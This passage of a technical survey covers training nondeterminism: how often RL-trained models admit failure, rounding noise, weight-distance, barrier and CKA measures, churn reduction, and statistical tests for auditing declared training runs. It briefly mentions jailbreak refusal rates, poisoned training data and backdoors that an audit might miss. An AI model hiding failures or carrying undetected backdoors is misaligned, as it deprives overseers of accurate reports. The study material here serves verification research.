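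This was the widest range from eight such tests, half of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. The standard deviation within a test was between 7 and 27 points, with a median of 10. For each of the four parent runs, the continuations covered a narrower range when they started from step 240 instead of step 150. Changes introduced later therefore had less effect, as with image classifiers, but in one case disclosure still ranged from 17.7% to 53.0% after only 60 steps.

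These continuations varied the sampling, not the rounding. They are relevant to numerical noise because rounding errors also change which tokens the model samples. They show that such changes can matter late in training, but not how often rounding alone would cause them.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

Feng and colleagues tested whether admissions of failure are unusually fragile by repeating the experiment with an unrelated phrase, "Thanks for the question." During fine-tuning, they included it in half of the solved examples and half of the failed ones, with no rule for when to use it. The model used the phrase in 49% of its responses before reinforcement learning, and in anywhere from 0% to 90% afterward across 20 different seeds.

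They then added a rule for when to use the same phrase. Each prompt ended with a marker, A or B, and the fine-tuning examples included the phrase after A and never after B. The reward still did not depend on the phrase. At step 300, 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

The contrast supports the reading that behaviour varies most when training specifies it only weakly. This is another case of underspecification, in which the reward consistently favours solving the puzzle but leaves another behaviour open. It would also explain why, on a separate test of 100 puzzles, the solve rates of the 20 original seed runs varied no more than chance would produce on a test of that size.

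But weak specification does not predict exactly how much a behaviour will vary. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced the report of failure with a nonsense sentence, about a copper kettle for some models and about roses for others. Both sentences had the same role in training, but across 20 seeds the kettle sentence appeared in 59% to 94% of failures and the roses sentence in 10% to 91%. The wording evidently matters too, and nobody has explained why.

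The format of a response also affects whether it admits failure. In the Countdown examples, the admission begins in a new paragraph. Feng and colleagues stopped failed responses just after the last attempt, inserted a paragraph break and let the model continue. Admissions became more frequent, and the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 15.6 to 6.9 points. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not reduce the variation further. At least some of the variation therefore comes from whether a response goes on to report the outcome after its last attempt. The experiment does not establish whether the model had internally represented the error.

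### Larger models, other tasks and the detector

All the following results come from runs with different seeds.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2%–90.3% | 37.5%–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0%–98.6% | 46%–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0%–77.0% | 15.0%–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 5.6%–62.8% | 30.2%–61.9% |

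In the shortest-path task, the model has to find the shortest route through a small grid. With the two small models, disclosure varies far more between runs than the solve rate does. With the two larger ones, the solve rate also varies considerably, so they are weaker examples of runs with the same score behaving differently. The 32B experiment asked for failure reports in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them, so the variation does not depend on that fine-tuning. The detector missed many of this model's admissions, and a correction based on reading samples puts the disclosure range at 17.3% to 100%.

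There is little direct evidence about rounding in larger models. Four runs of a 14B model with different configurations ended with disclosure rates of 12.5%, 53.3%, 87.4% and 93.3%, but these runs also differed in the type or number of GPUs, and their reward included a length penalty.

Some models and methods vary much less between runs. In eight runs with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, disclosure stayed between 67.3% and 81.4%. Three runs of a distilled model (a model trained to imitate a larger one) also ended with similar results. Feng and colleagues therefore treat large variation as a possible failure of this kind of training, not as something that always happens.

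Some of the measured variation is in how the runs word their admissions. The detector agreed with human readers on 80 of 97 labels, and all 17 errors were missed admissions. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation across the 20 seeds fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points, still more than twice that of the solve rate. The published results for the six splits use the narrow detector, so a run may score low on disclosure partly because it switched to phrases that the detector does not recognize.

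The results also depend on the choice of 300 steps. Three of the 1.5B runs continued to step 600, where disclosure had fallen to 3.9%, 0% and 0%. Perhaps all such runs eventually lose the behaviour, and the differences at step 300 reflect how quickly they lose it. However, disclosure in five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 91.8% at step 600.

### Anchoring to the starting model

If the reward leaves a behaviour open, one remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. For each token, let d be the log-probability under the starting model minus the log-probability under the current one. Feng and colleagues added a penalty proportional to

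β (e^d − d − 1)

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart in either direction. They set β to 0.04 and applied the penalty only to failed responses in the correct format, so that successful responses could change freely.

| Setting | Pairs of runs | Spread of disclosure, relative to no anchor | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 47% | −6.0 |
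| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 32% | +6.9 |

With the anchor, the 1.5B models became more consistent but solved fewer problems. Part of the gain in consistency comes from slower learning. By step 150, the Countdown runs without the anchor had about the same solve rate as the anchored runs at step 300. The standard deviation of disclosure in the unanchored runs was 13.9 points at step 150 and 18.9 at step 300, compared with 8.9 for the anchored runs at step 300. The anchor therefore reduces variation between runs at equal solve rates, but by less than the difference in the table. At 7B the solve rate rose, but this result comes from one model on one task.

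The drawback is hard to avoid by anchoring only the final report. Anchoring a short stretch of text around the report did not detectably reduce the variation, perhaps because the penalty then covered too few tokens. Anchoring the failed reasoning that precedes the report reduced the variation about as much as the full anchor did, but the drawback was also about as large.

Anchoring may also make disclosure more consistent across the six splits, but this is only an inference, because the anchor experiments varied the seed or the sampling instead. A developer who knows in advance which behaviour to preserve can instead reward admissions directly. In experiments on programming tasks, however, a reward alone could not restore reports that the model had stopped producing, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model still sometimes gives.

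### When rounding changes the score as well

Numerical differences can sometimes change the score. Reinforcement learning usually generates text with one program and computes the updates with another. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Zhu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with two ordinary programs and once with versions that agreed in every bit. Scores were almost the same for the first 120 steps. Later, the ordinary run's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while the bit-exact run finished at 36.7%.

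This is compatible with the findings of Feng and colleagues, because the error has a different structure. The generating program tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training program does. The differences on those tokens tend to have the same sign, so they add up over a long response, whereas random errors would partly cancel. Changing how a batch is split does not by itself create this bias. Zhu and colleagues also had only one run of each kind.

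Researchers disagree about how much of the instability is due to rounding. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls rounding the root cause and reports that switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer resolution than the usual BF16, effectively removes the mismatch and stabilizes training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that FP16 runs collapsed much as BF16 runs did, and that lowering the learning rate on a schedule prevented the collapse. Rounding may cause the initial disturbance, and the size of the updates may determine whether it grows, which would fit the behaviour of the image classifiers studied by Sun and colleagues.

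### Studies that found little divergence

Several recent projects report that repeated runs agree well. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to locate items on a computer screen, and three seeds finished within 0.9 points of each other on every test. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found matching scores in three reinforcement-learning runs with slightly different settings. *UniMaia* (2026), which trains a chess model that follows instructions in ordinary language, comes closer to isolating numerical noise. With fixed seeds on one system, repeated runs had nearly identical training curves, although data loading may also have varied slightly. But these projects compared only scores or training curves, which were also fairly stable in Feng and colleagues' 1.5B runs, and did not check for differences in behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

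*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) did measure such behaviour. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model twice with the same seed, software and type of GPU, so the two copies differed only in numerical noise. Both scored about 58% on average across ten benchmarks. The researchers then gave the copies the same safety training and measured how often each refused 3,212 disguised harmful requests.

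Refusal rates on individual requests correlated at 0.851 between the two copies, compared with 0.814 between models pretrained with different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training. Numerical noise during pretraining therefore removed almost four fifths of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run. The exact fraction is uncertain because the comparison uses only one pair of copies trained on identical hardware and software.

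Noise in the safety training had much less effect. When Chang and colleagues repeated one such run, refusal rates on seven collections of prompts changed by 0.1 to 1.6 points, compared with up to 7.6 points when they changed the seed. Two differences may explain the sharp contrast with the six splits. The safety training used fixed examples, so a rounding error could not change the text the model learned from. Those examples also taught refusal directly, whereas the reward in Countdown ignored admissions of failure.

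## How weight distance, loss barriers and internal similarity relate to agreement on answers

The comparisons so far relied mainly on the models' outputs. Anyone with copies of two trained models can also compare their weights or the activations of their hidden neurons (the values these neurons produce for each input). In general, a small difference in weights does not guarantee similar answers, and a large one does not rule them out.

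### Four measures

Let u and v be the lists of all the weights in two models with the same architecture. The weight distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

distance(u, v) = √ Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Weight distance depends on how many weights a network has and how large they are, so a distance of 40 can be large in one network and small in another.

The loss barrier depends on the networks that lie between the two models. Average the weights, taking a share α from u and 1 − α from v, and measure the loss L of the resulting network. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds the same average of the two models' own losses:

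barrier(u, v) = max over α of [ L(αu + (1 − α)v) − αL(u) − (1 − α)L(v) ]

Researchers call two models linearly connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this commonly happens when the models share the early part of their training or when the neurons of one have been rearranged to match the other.

Such rearranging is possible because the hidden neurons in a layer have no natural order. If a neuron moves to another position and takes its incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network still computes the same function. Writing P[v] for the weights v after such a reordering,

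barrier after matching = min over P of barrier(u, P[v])

A layer of just ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orders, so trying every order is impractical. Matching methods instead pair up similar neurons by solving an assignment problem, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes. These methods may miss the best order, so the barrier they find is an upper limit on the lowest barrier that any order would give.

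Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations instead of weights. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when both networks place the same pairs of inputs close together. Some studies convert it to an angle, arccos(CKA), which is 0 for a perfect match and π/2 for activations with nothing in common.

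### A network with four weights

A tiny network shows how far these measures can depart from agreement on answers. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, which use ReLU and so replace negative values with zero:

f(x) = c₁ ReLU(a₁x) + c₂ ReLU(a₂x)

With (a₁, a₂, c₁, c₂) = (1, −1, 1, −1), the first neuron handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and f(x) = x. Swapping the two neurons gives the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) and exactly the same function. Each list of weights has length 2, and the distance between them is

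√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4

which is the largest distance possible between two lists of that length. Halfway between them every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the training examples are x = −1 and x = 1, with correct answers −1 and 1, the squared error is 0 for both models and 1 at the midpoint. The loss barrier is therefore 1, although the models never disagree. Matching the neurons reduces both the distance and the barrier to zero, and CKA is 1 even without matching.

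Matching does not always help. Multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing c₁ by 10 again leaves the function unchanged, but it moves the weights by 9.04, and no reordering can undo that. Halfway along the line between the two sets of weights, the output for x = 1 is three times the correct value, so there is also a barrier. CKA also falls, to 0.80 on the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

The original network can be used as a classifier that labels an input "positive" if f(x) is greater than 1. Raising c₁ from 1 to 1.001 then raises the output for x = 0.9995 from 0.9995 to about 1.0005, which flips the label. This weight distance of 0.001 changes an answer that a distance of 4 did not change. All inputs between about 0.999 and 1 also flip, so the churn depends on how many test inputs lie in that range.

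The same reasoning applies to any classifier. Let p and q be the probabilities that two models give to the classes, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose the first model prefers class a by a margin γ over every other class, while the second prefers class b. Then p_a − p_b ≥ γ and q_a − q_b ≤ 0, and subtracting gives

γ ≤ (p_a − q_a) + (q_b − p_b) ≤ D

A label can therefore flip only if the probabilities move by at least the margin. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use this relation to prove a bound on churn that does not include the weights. The bound implies that making the models' outputs more alike or widening their margins can reduce churn.

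### What each measure ignores

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures of similarity between networks and divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare activations. Outputs are easier to compare because each one has the same meaning in both models, such as the output for "cat". Hidden neurons have no such fixed meaning, so a representational measure has to treat some sets of activations as equivalent even though their numbers differ.

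The survey lists six kinds of change that such measures may ignore, from simple reordering of the neurons to any combination of stretching, rotating and shifting. A measure that ignores too much cannot distinguish between layers. For example, if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change treats all tables of full rank as equivalent. CKA is stricter because it ignores rotations and reflections (which include reordering), uniform scaling and constant shifts, but not the rescaling of a single neuron. None of this tolerance is appropriate for outputs, since a measure that ignores order would treat a model that is certain of "cat" and one that is certain of "dog" as identical.

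| Measure | Can differ when the functions are identical? | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Yes, after reordering or rescaling neurons | None in the weights, but its size does not indicate their effect |
| Loss barrier | Yes, for the same reasons | Different answers, if the average loss stays low along the line |
| Barrier after matching | Yes, after rescaling | The same as the ordinary barrier |
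| CKA | Yes, after rescaling single neurons | Differences in later layers, or in small details of the activations |
| Churn | No | Confidence, and behaviour on inputs outside the test set |

Klabunde and colleagues also point out that two models can give the same outputs with quite different activations, but if their outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

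Real networks can have high barriers between them and still have low churn. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on a number-theory task, each about 99% accurate. Without neuron matching, accuracy fell sharply somewhere along the straight line between the two models' weights for all 1,225 pairs, on average to 44%. Churn between any two models was still at most about 2%, because they can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong.

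Linear classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained with different seeds gave different labels on 5.5% of the test images, even though the loss barrier between any two of them is zero. The barrier is zero because their loss is convex, which means the loss at an average of two sets of weights never exceeds the average of the two losses.

Weights can also move a long way without affecting any output on a given dataset. For example, if an input pixel is black in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studied less obvious cases in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. In the second and third hidden layers of well-trained networks, 16% to 64% of the independent directions in which a layer's weights could move had no effect on the outputs for 10,000 training images, as long as the move was too small to switch a neuron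 on or off. In one smaller network, the weights could typically move about 300 times further in such directions than in random ones.

Two models in such a region agree on the whole dataset and have no barrier between them, however far apart their weights are. But this is guaranteed only for that dataset. The models could still give different answers for an image in which the black pixel is white, and neither the barrier nor churn on the original images would reveal that disagreement.

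### Disturbing a single run

Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran a "spawn-and-perturb" experiment to find out what usually happens when a tiny disturbance enters training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and added a small disturbance to the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and augmentation, and compared the results. All computations were deterministic, and without a disturbance the two copies finished identical. The experiment therefore varied neither the seed nor the natural numerical noise.

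Altıntaş and colleagues disturbed the weights in two ways. One disturbance followed the gradient from a single extra batch of images, which imitates an additional training step. The other was random, in the proportions of the network's initial weights. They measured each disturbance relative to the length of the initial weight vector, so 0.01 means roughly 1% of that length. The smallest disturbance changed a single weight and was, they report, well below the noise that hardware produces.

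The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Changing one weight at the start produced a large loss barrier between the finished models. Ordinary rounding differences are larger than that change, so two same-seed runs on a nondeterministic GPU should normally have a barrier between them too.

This sensitivity faded quickly. The barriers were much lower when the disturbance came 0.5% of the way through training. At that point, the network had trained for only 125 steps, less than a third of the first pass through the data, and the learning rate was still rising to its peak. Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10% of the initial weights produced a barrier. The direction of the disturbance hardly mattered at initialization, but later the networks were more robust to random disturbances than to those along a gradient.

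Altıntaş and colleagues then tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. Matching the neurons did not reduce the barriers. A better matching method might find an order that does, but they consider this unlikely because the same method does reduce barriers between networks that start from different initial weights. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions. The four-weight example suggests caution, since rescaled neurons also cause barriers that no reordering removes. Their comparison of activations is therefore important additional evidence. Larger and earlier disturbances produced a larger CKA angle, and pairs with higher barriers tended to have larger angles. However, rescaling can affect this comparison too.

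They averaged the predictions of each pair but did not measure churn. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the average was more accurate when the CKA angle between the two models was larger, which suggests that models with different activations also make different mistakes. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not follow this pattern.

Even pairs with no loss barrier had a CKA angle above zero. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that linearly connected networks can perform differently on individual examples, as the linear classifiers do.

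The best evidence on how natural numerical noise affects activations comes from Summers and Dinneen, who measured CKA between every pair of 25 models for each source of randomness. In most of the six layers they examined, cuDNN noise alone made activations about as dissimilar as new initial weights did. The sources differed most clearly after the first block of layers, but even those differences were small compared with the differences between layers.

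A wider, shallower network and a longer learning-rate warmup each made training less sensitive and lowered the barriers, and combining them worked better than either alone. But even the combination did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start of training. Altıntaş and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both.

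### Where weight distance and barriers part ways

In the ResNet-20 experiments, weight distance predicted the loss barrier well. The barrier rose by a roughly constant percentage with each equal increase in distance, across different optimizers, batch sizes and architectures.

Distance and barrier had little or no correlation, however, for BERT fine-tuned on several language tasks or for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The relationship is not limited to small image classifiers, since OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, showed a fairly clear correlation when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Neither a model's size nor its subject therefore explains when distance is informative, and Altıntaş and colleagues do not identify the cause.

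The clearest separation comes from a ResNet-50 that they first trained fully on one image collection and then fine-tuned on another:

| Fine-tuning | Size of disturbance | Point in fine-tuning | Weight distance at the end | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 0.005% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.005% | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 10% | 38.0 | 0.00 |
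| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.00001 | 0.005% | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.005% | 70.7 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.00001 | 10% | 64.1 | 0.00 |

Making the disturbance a thousand times larger increased the final distance by only 3% to 4%. The distance is therefore almost useless for identifying what caused the divergence, and here it doesn't predict the barrier either.

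Altıntaş and colleagues tracked the weight distance and loss barriers between runs during the training of the ResNet-20. Neither grew exponentially, and the curves for different sizes of disturbance were nearly indistinguishable. If the gap between runs had grown exponentially throughout training, a disturbance a thousand times larger would have led to a gap a thousand times larger. A short burst of exponential growth at the start, followed by slower drift, would fit both observations, but the measurements do not establish that one occurred.

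Pretraining usually makes a network less sensitive, but more pretraining does not always help. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 from copies saved later in pretraining gave lower barriers. For BERT, Altıntaş and colleagues compared copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the 2-million-step copy had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo-1B also became more sensitive with longer pretraining. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

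### Does late noise matter?

The rapid fall in barriers seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, who found that accuracy varied almost as much when noise began after epoch 50 of 500 as when it was present from the start. Their training was 10% complete by then, whereas networks in the spawn-and-perturb experiment had already become much more stable after 0.5% of training.

Altıntaş and colleagues disturbed the weights once, whereas Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until training ended. In a direct comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues found that a single disturbance gives lower barriers than continuing noise, so their main results understate its effect. Summers and Dinneen's models also had 450 epochs left when the noise began, about seven times the entire 64-epoch run of the ResNet-20 that Altıntaş and colleagues trained.

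However, continuing noise does not explain the whole conflict, because barriers can disappear even while the randomness continues. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), several copies of a network see the same data order up to a chosen epoch and different orders from then on. This change of seed disturbs training much more than rounding does. The copies still end up linearly connected if they separate after a certain point, which comes early in training.

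The choice of measure explains more of the apparent conflict between these findings. A loss barrier is a rise in average loss between two models, while the spread of accuracy comes from individual test images that change between right and wrong. Two runs that separate at epoch 50 can therefore remain linearly connected and still give different answers to many borderline images.

The spread of accuracy is also insensitive to a fall in churn, because it varies with the square root of churn when errors are independent. If churn fell by about 19%, from 10.7% to roughly 8.7%, the standard deviation of accuracy would fall by only 10%. Summers and Dinneen's standard deviations are uncertain by almost 10%, so such a fall could easily go undetected in their data. A fall in churn would agree with Jordan's finding that a change to one weight causes less disagreement the later it happens.

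A fall of that size would still leave most of the churn. Most likely, the first training steps largely determine whether two runs end up linearly connected, while disagreement on individual inputs declines much more gradually. Testing this directly would require measuring barriers and churn on the same pairs of models, which neither study did.

### More agreement from the same weights

Churn can also fall when the weights of different runs come no closer together. Summers and Dinneen tested several ways of averaging predictions on CIFAR-10, with all sources of randomness varying between runs:

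| Method | Training cost | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1× | 10.7% |
| Average of 2 models | 2× | 6.9% |
| Average of 5 models | 5× | 4.1% |
| Average of 10 models | 10× | 2.9% |
| Average of 20 models | 20× | 2.0% |
| Average of 5 snapshots from one run | 1× | 6.1% |
| Single model, averaged over altered copies of each image | 1× | 6.9% |
| Snapshots and altered copies together | 1× | 4.6% |

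Averaging the predictions of n independent models should shrink their random part by a factor of about √n, so fewer images have a margin small enough for the remaining randomness to flip the label. If churn shrank in proportion, averaging 20 models would reduce it to 2.4%, and the measured value is slightly lower. Each of the 20 models is still an ordinary run with its own weights.

Jordan also averaged each model's predictions over mirrored and shifted copies of each image (test-time augmentation). This reduced churn by more than a third, even though it left the weights, and therefore the weight distance between models, unchanged.

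The snapshots come from a single run in which the learning rate repeatedly falls to zero and jumps back up. The developer saves the model at the end of each of five cycles and averages the saved models' predictions. This requires no extra training, but every prediction requires running five models. Snapshot averaging did not help on MNIST, where churn stayed at about 0.55%. Averaging over shifted copies of each image reduced it to 0.38%. On ImageNet, mirrored and shifted copies lowered churn only from 20.7% to 18.2%.

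### Training models to agree

A developer who can run only one model can try to increase agreement during training. In co-distillation, two or more copies of a network train at the same time, and each learns to match both the correct answers and the other copies' predictions. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, mainly to spread training over more machines. They chose to match predictions because weights, unlike outputs, have no consistent meaning across copies.

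One study measured churn in a network that predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement. It retrained the network five times and measured churn as the average difference in predicted probability between retrained versions, rather than counting changed labels. The difference was 0.029 for ordinary training, 0.022 for an average of two models and 0.019 for a single model from a co-distilled pair.

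Bhojanapalli and colleagues adapted the method specifically to reduce churn. They train two models together by minimizing

L(w₁) + L(w₂) + β × average of Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for an input, j runs over the classes, and β sets the strength of the pull towards agreement. The last term is zero when the predictions match. They increase β gradually from zero, because the models' early predictions are too poor to be worth imitating. At the end they keep one of the two models. They also tried an entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions and so widens the margins.

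| Method | Training cost | Churn, CIFAR-10 | Churn, CIFAR-100 | Churn, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.7% | 26.8% | 15.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 5.6% | 26.6% | 14.9% |
| One model trained to imitate an average of two | 3× | 4.5% | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.3% | 17.7% | 11.5% |
| Co-distillation and entropy penalty | 2× | 4.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% |

The churn in the table is between models from separate training runs, not between the two partners in one run. These models agreed more often even though they never exchanged predictions and had different initial weights, data order and augmentation. A plausible reason is that each pair of partners settles on something close to an average of two models, and such averages vary less from run to run.

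Co-distillation also improved accuracy on all three collections, by between 0.7 and 3.3 points, so some of the lower churn reflects fewer errors. The entropy penalty helped little by itself, and on ImageNet it raised the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.037 to 0.062. Co-distillation lowered this error to 0.024.

Neither Anil and colleagues nor Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured weight distance in these experiments. The training objective penalizes differences between the two models' predictions but not between their weights, so there is little reason to expect the weights to converge, though this is an inference.

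Churn can also fall without any partner model, if the training labels are less abrupt. Ordinary label smoothing replaces a label of 100% "cat" with a mixture of mostly "cat" and a little of every other class. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, add information about similar examples. They first train a preliminary model and use its outputs to find the k nearest neighbours of each training example. They then train the final model on the labels

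new label = (1 − a) × original + a × [ b × uniform + (1 − b) × neighbours' average ]

where "uniform" gives every class the same probability, a sets the amount of smoothing, and b divides it between the uniform part and the neighbours. An example with a wrong label, surrounded by correctly labelled ones, then has less power to pull the model in an arbitrary direction.

Bahri and Jiang trained five models per method with different random initial weights and data orders. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, churn fell from 14.6% with ordinary training to 11.0%, compared with 12.5% for the better of two versions of co-distillation. On smile detection in photographs, it fell from 7.3% to 5.5%. Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered churn on SVHN further, to 9.6%. The improvements over ordinary training are probably somewhat overstated, because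 Bahri and Jiang chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, and ordinary training had no such settings.

They too measured only accuracy and churn, not weights or activations. Their experiments and those on co-distillation also changed the seed between runs, so it is unknown how much churn would fall if the runs differed only in numerical noise. The reduction may well be smaller where runs with the same seed already agree more often.

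## What a comparison of finished models can tell an auditor

When an auditor repeats a declared training run, the resulting model will usually differ from the developer's even if the developer was honest, because the auditor rarely has the same hardware. The auditor must decide whether numerical noise could have caused the difference, or whether the developer used a different seed, different data or fewer steps. Measures of divergence can serve as statistical tests for this, but a measure that describes the difference between two models well can still be poor at distinguishing these causes.

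### False alarms and misses

The auditor picks a measure of difference d and a tolerance τ, and accepts the run if d is at most τ. It can make two kinds of error:

false-alarm rate = P(d > τ, if the run was honest)

miss rate = P(d ≤ τ, if the run was changed)

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) use the same two quantities in *SciCheck*, a system for verifying training runs in scientific work. They point out that a lower tolerance catches more cheats but also rejects more honest developers.

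Suppose that d is roughly normally distributed, with average m₀ and standard deviation s₀ for honest repeats, and m₁ and s₁ for changed runs. To keep false alarms at or below 5%, τ must be at least m₀ + 1.645 s₀. To keep misses at or below 5%, it must be at most m₁ − 1.645 s₁. Both are possible only if

(m₁ − m₀) / (s₀ + s₁) ≥ 1.645

The ratio on the left is the separation between honest and changed runs. It depends on how much the noise varies, not on its average size. An auditor could easily catch a cheat that raised churn to 15% if honest repeats always disagreed on 10% to 11% of the images, but not if they disagreed on anywhere from 2% to 20%.

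### Accuracy

Comparing accuracy is a weak test for cheating. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points across runs that differed only in cuDNN noise, so the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.22 × √2, or 0.31 points. If the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.61 points in either direction, 5% of runs without cheating will be flagged. Cheating would then have to lower accuracy by about 1.1 points for the auditor to detect it 95% of the time. If it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the developer skipped a little training, the auditor will miss it about nine times out of ten.

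Training more repeats helps only a little. Averaging them removes the randomness on the auditor's side, but the declared model still comes from a single run, so even an unlimited number of repeats lowers the 1.1 points only to about 0.8. A larger test set helps more, because most of the variation comes from the finite number of images. With a million images and models as stable as Jordan's (which differed in their seeds), the auditor could reliably detect a loss of about 0.2 points.

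An auditor cannot detect a changed seed by comparing the models' accuracy on any test set, because different seeds give nearly the same average accuracy. Comparing accuracy also fails to reveal a backdoor that affects only a few unusual inputs.

### Churn of 10.5% against 10.7%

Churn seems more promising because it compares individual answers. In Summers and Dinneen's main experiment, it averaged 10.5% between runs that differed only in cuDNN noise and 10.7% between runs in which all sources of randomness varied. An auditor usually has only one pair of models, so it needs to know how precisely the test set measures churn. For churn c on n independently chosen images, the standard error is

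√(c(1 − c)/n) = √(0.105 × 0.895 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. The gap between the two averages is only 0.2 points. The separation is about 0.3, far below the required 1.645.

An auditor who sets the tolerance at 11.0% rejects 5% of honest repeats but accepts 84% of the runs with different seeds. An auditor who sets it at 10.6%, halfway between the averages, misjudges 37% of the runs of each kind, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

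The standard error is a slight overestimate if every comparison uses the same 10,000 images. Some images almost never cause disagreement, and these add little variation from one pair of models to the next. If each image has only two plausible labels, two runs disagree on it with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Then r(1 − r) is at least r/2, and if disagreements on different images are independent, the standard deviation of churn is at least

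√(c/2n) = √(0.105 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0023

Even with this smaller figure, 78% of the runs with different seeds would pass at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A larger test set could in principle separate the averages. The auditor would need about 256,000 images to bring both error rates to 5%, and about a million to detect a change in the data order alone, for which churn averaged 10.6%. These numbers are rough because the published averages are rounded, and they assume that all honest pairs have the same underlying churn.

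The test fails because numerical noise alone makes two runs in this set-up differ about as much as they ever do. Changing one bit of one weight has the same effect, and adding a few poisoned examples to the training data very probably would too. An auditor who already knows that the runs weren't identical can therefore infer almost nothing about the cause from churn of about 10.6%.

The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues are much more favourable to an auditor. Noise alone gave 3.7% churn on a GPU, while a different data order and augmentation gave 5.85%. That gap is about five times the summed standard errors, so one pair of models would normally be enough to tell the two apart. The same test can therefore work for one training set-up and fail for another, and the auditor can find out which only by training several honest repeats.

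The auditor can also use those repeats in a test that doesn't assume a distribution for churn. It trains m models, adds the declared one, and calculates each model's average churn against all the others. If the declared model comes from the same process, the chance that it has the highest average is only 1/(m + 1). Rejecting a run when its model has the highest average, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes 19 repeats, which few auditors could afford for a large model. The auditor also needs the same type of hardware as the developer, since noise varies with the GPU.

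### Weight distance of 1.1 against 133.2

A comparison of weights has given a much clearer result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, studied the auditor's problem directly: two parties train the same model on different types of GPU. With the same software, seed and deterministic routines, repeats on one type of GPU were identical, but different types gave different models. They compared this numerical noise with the effect of changing the data order, averaging over ten pairs of models:

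| Measure | Different GPU type | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 1.1 ± 0.07 | 133.2 ± 9 |
| Distance between outputs | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 5.3 ± 0.03 |

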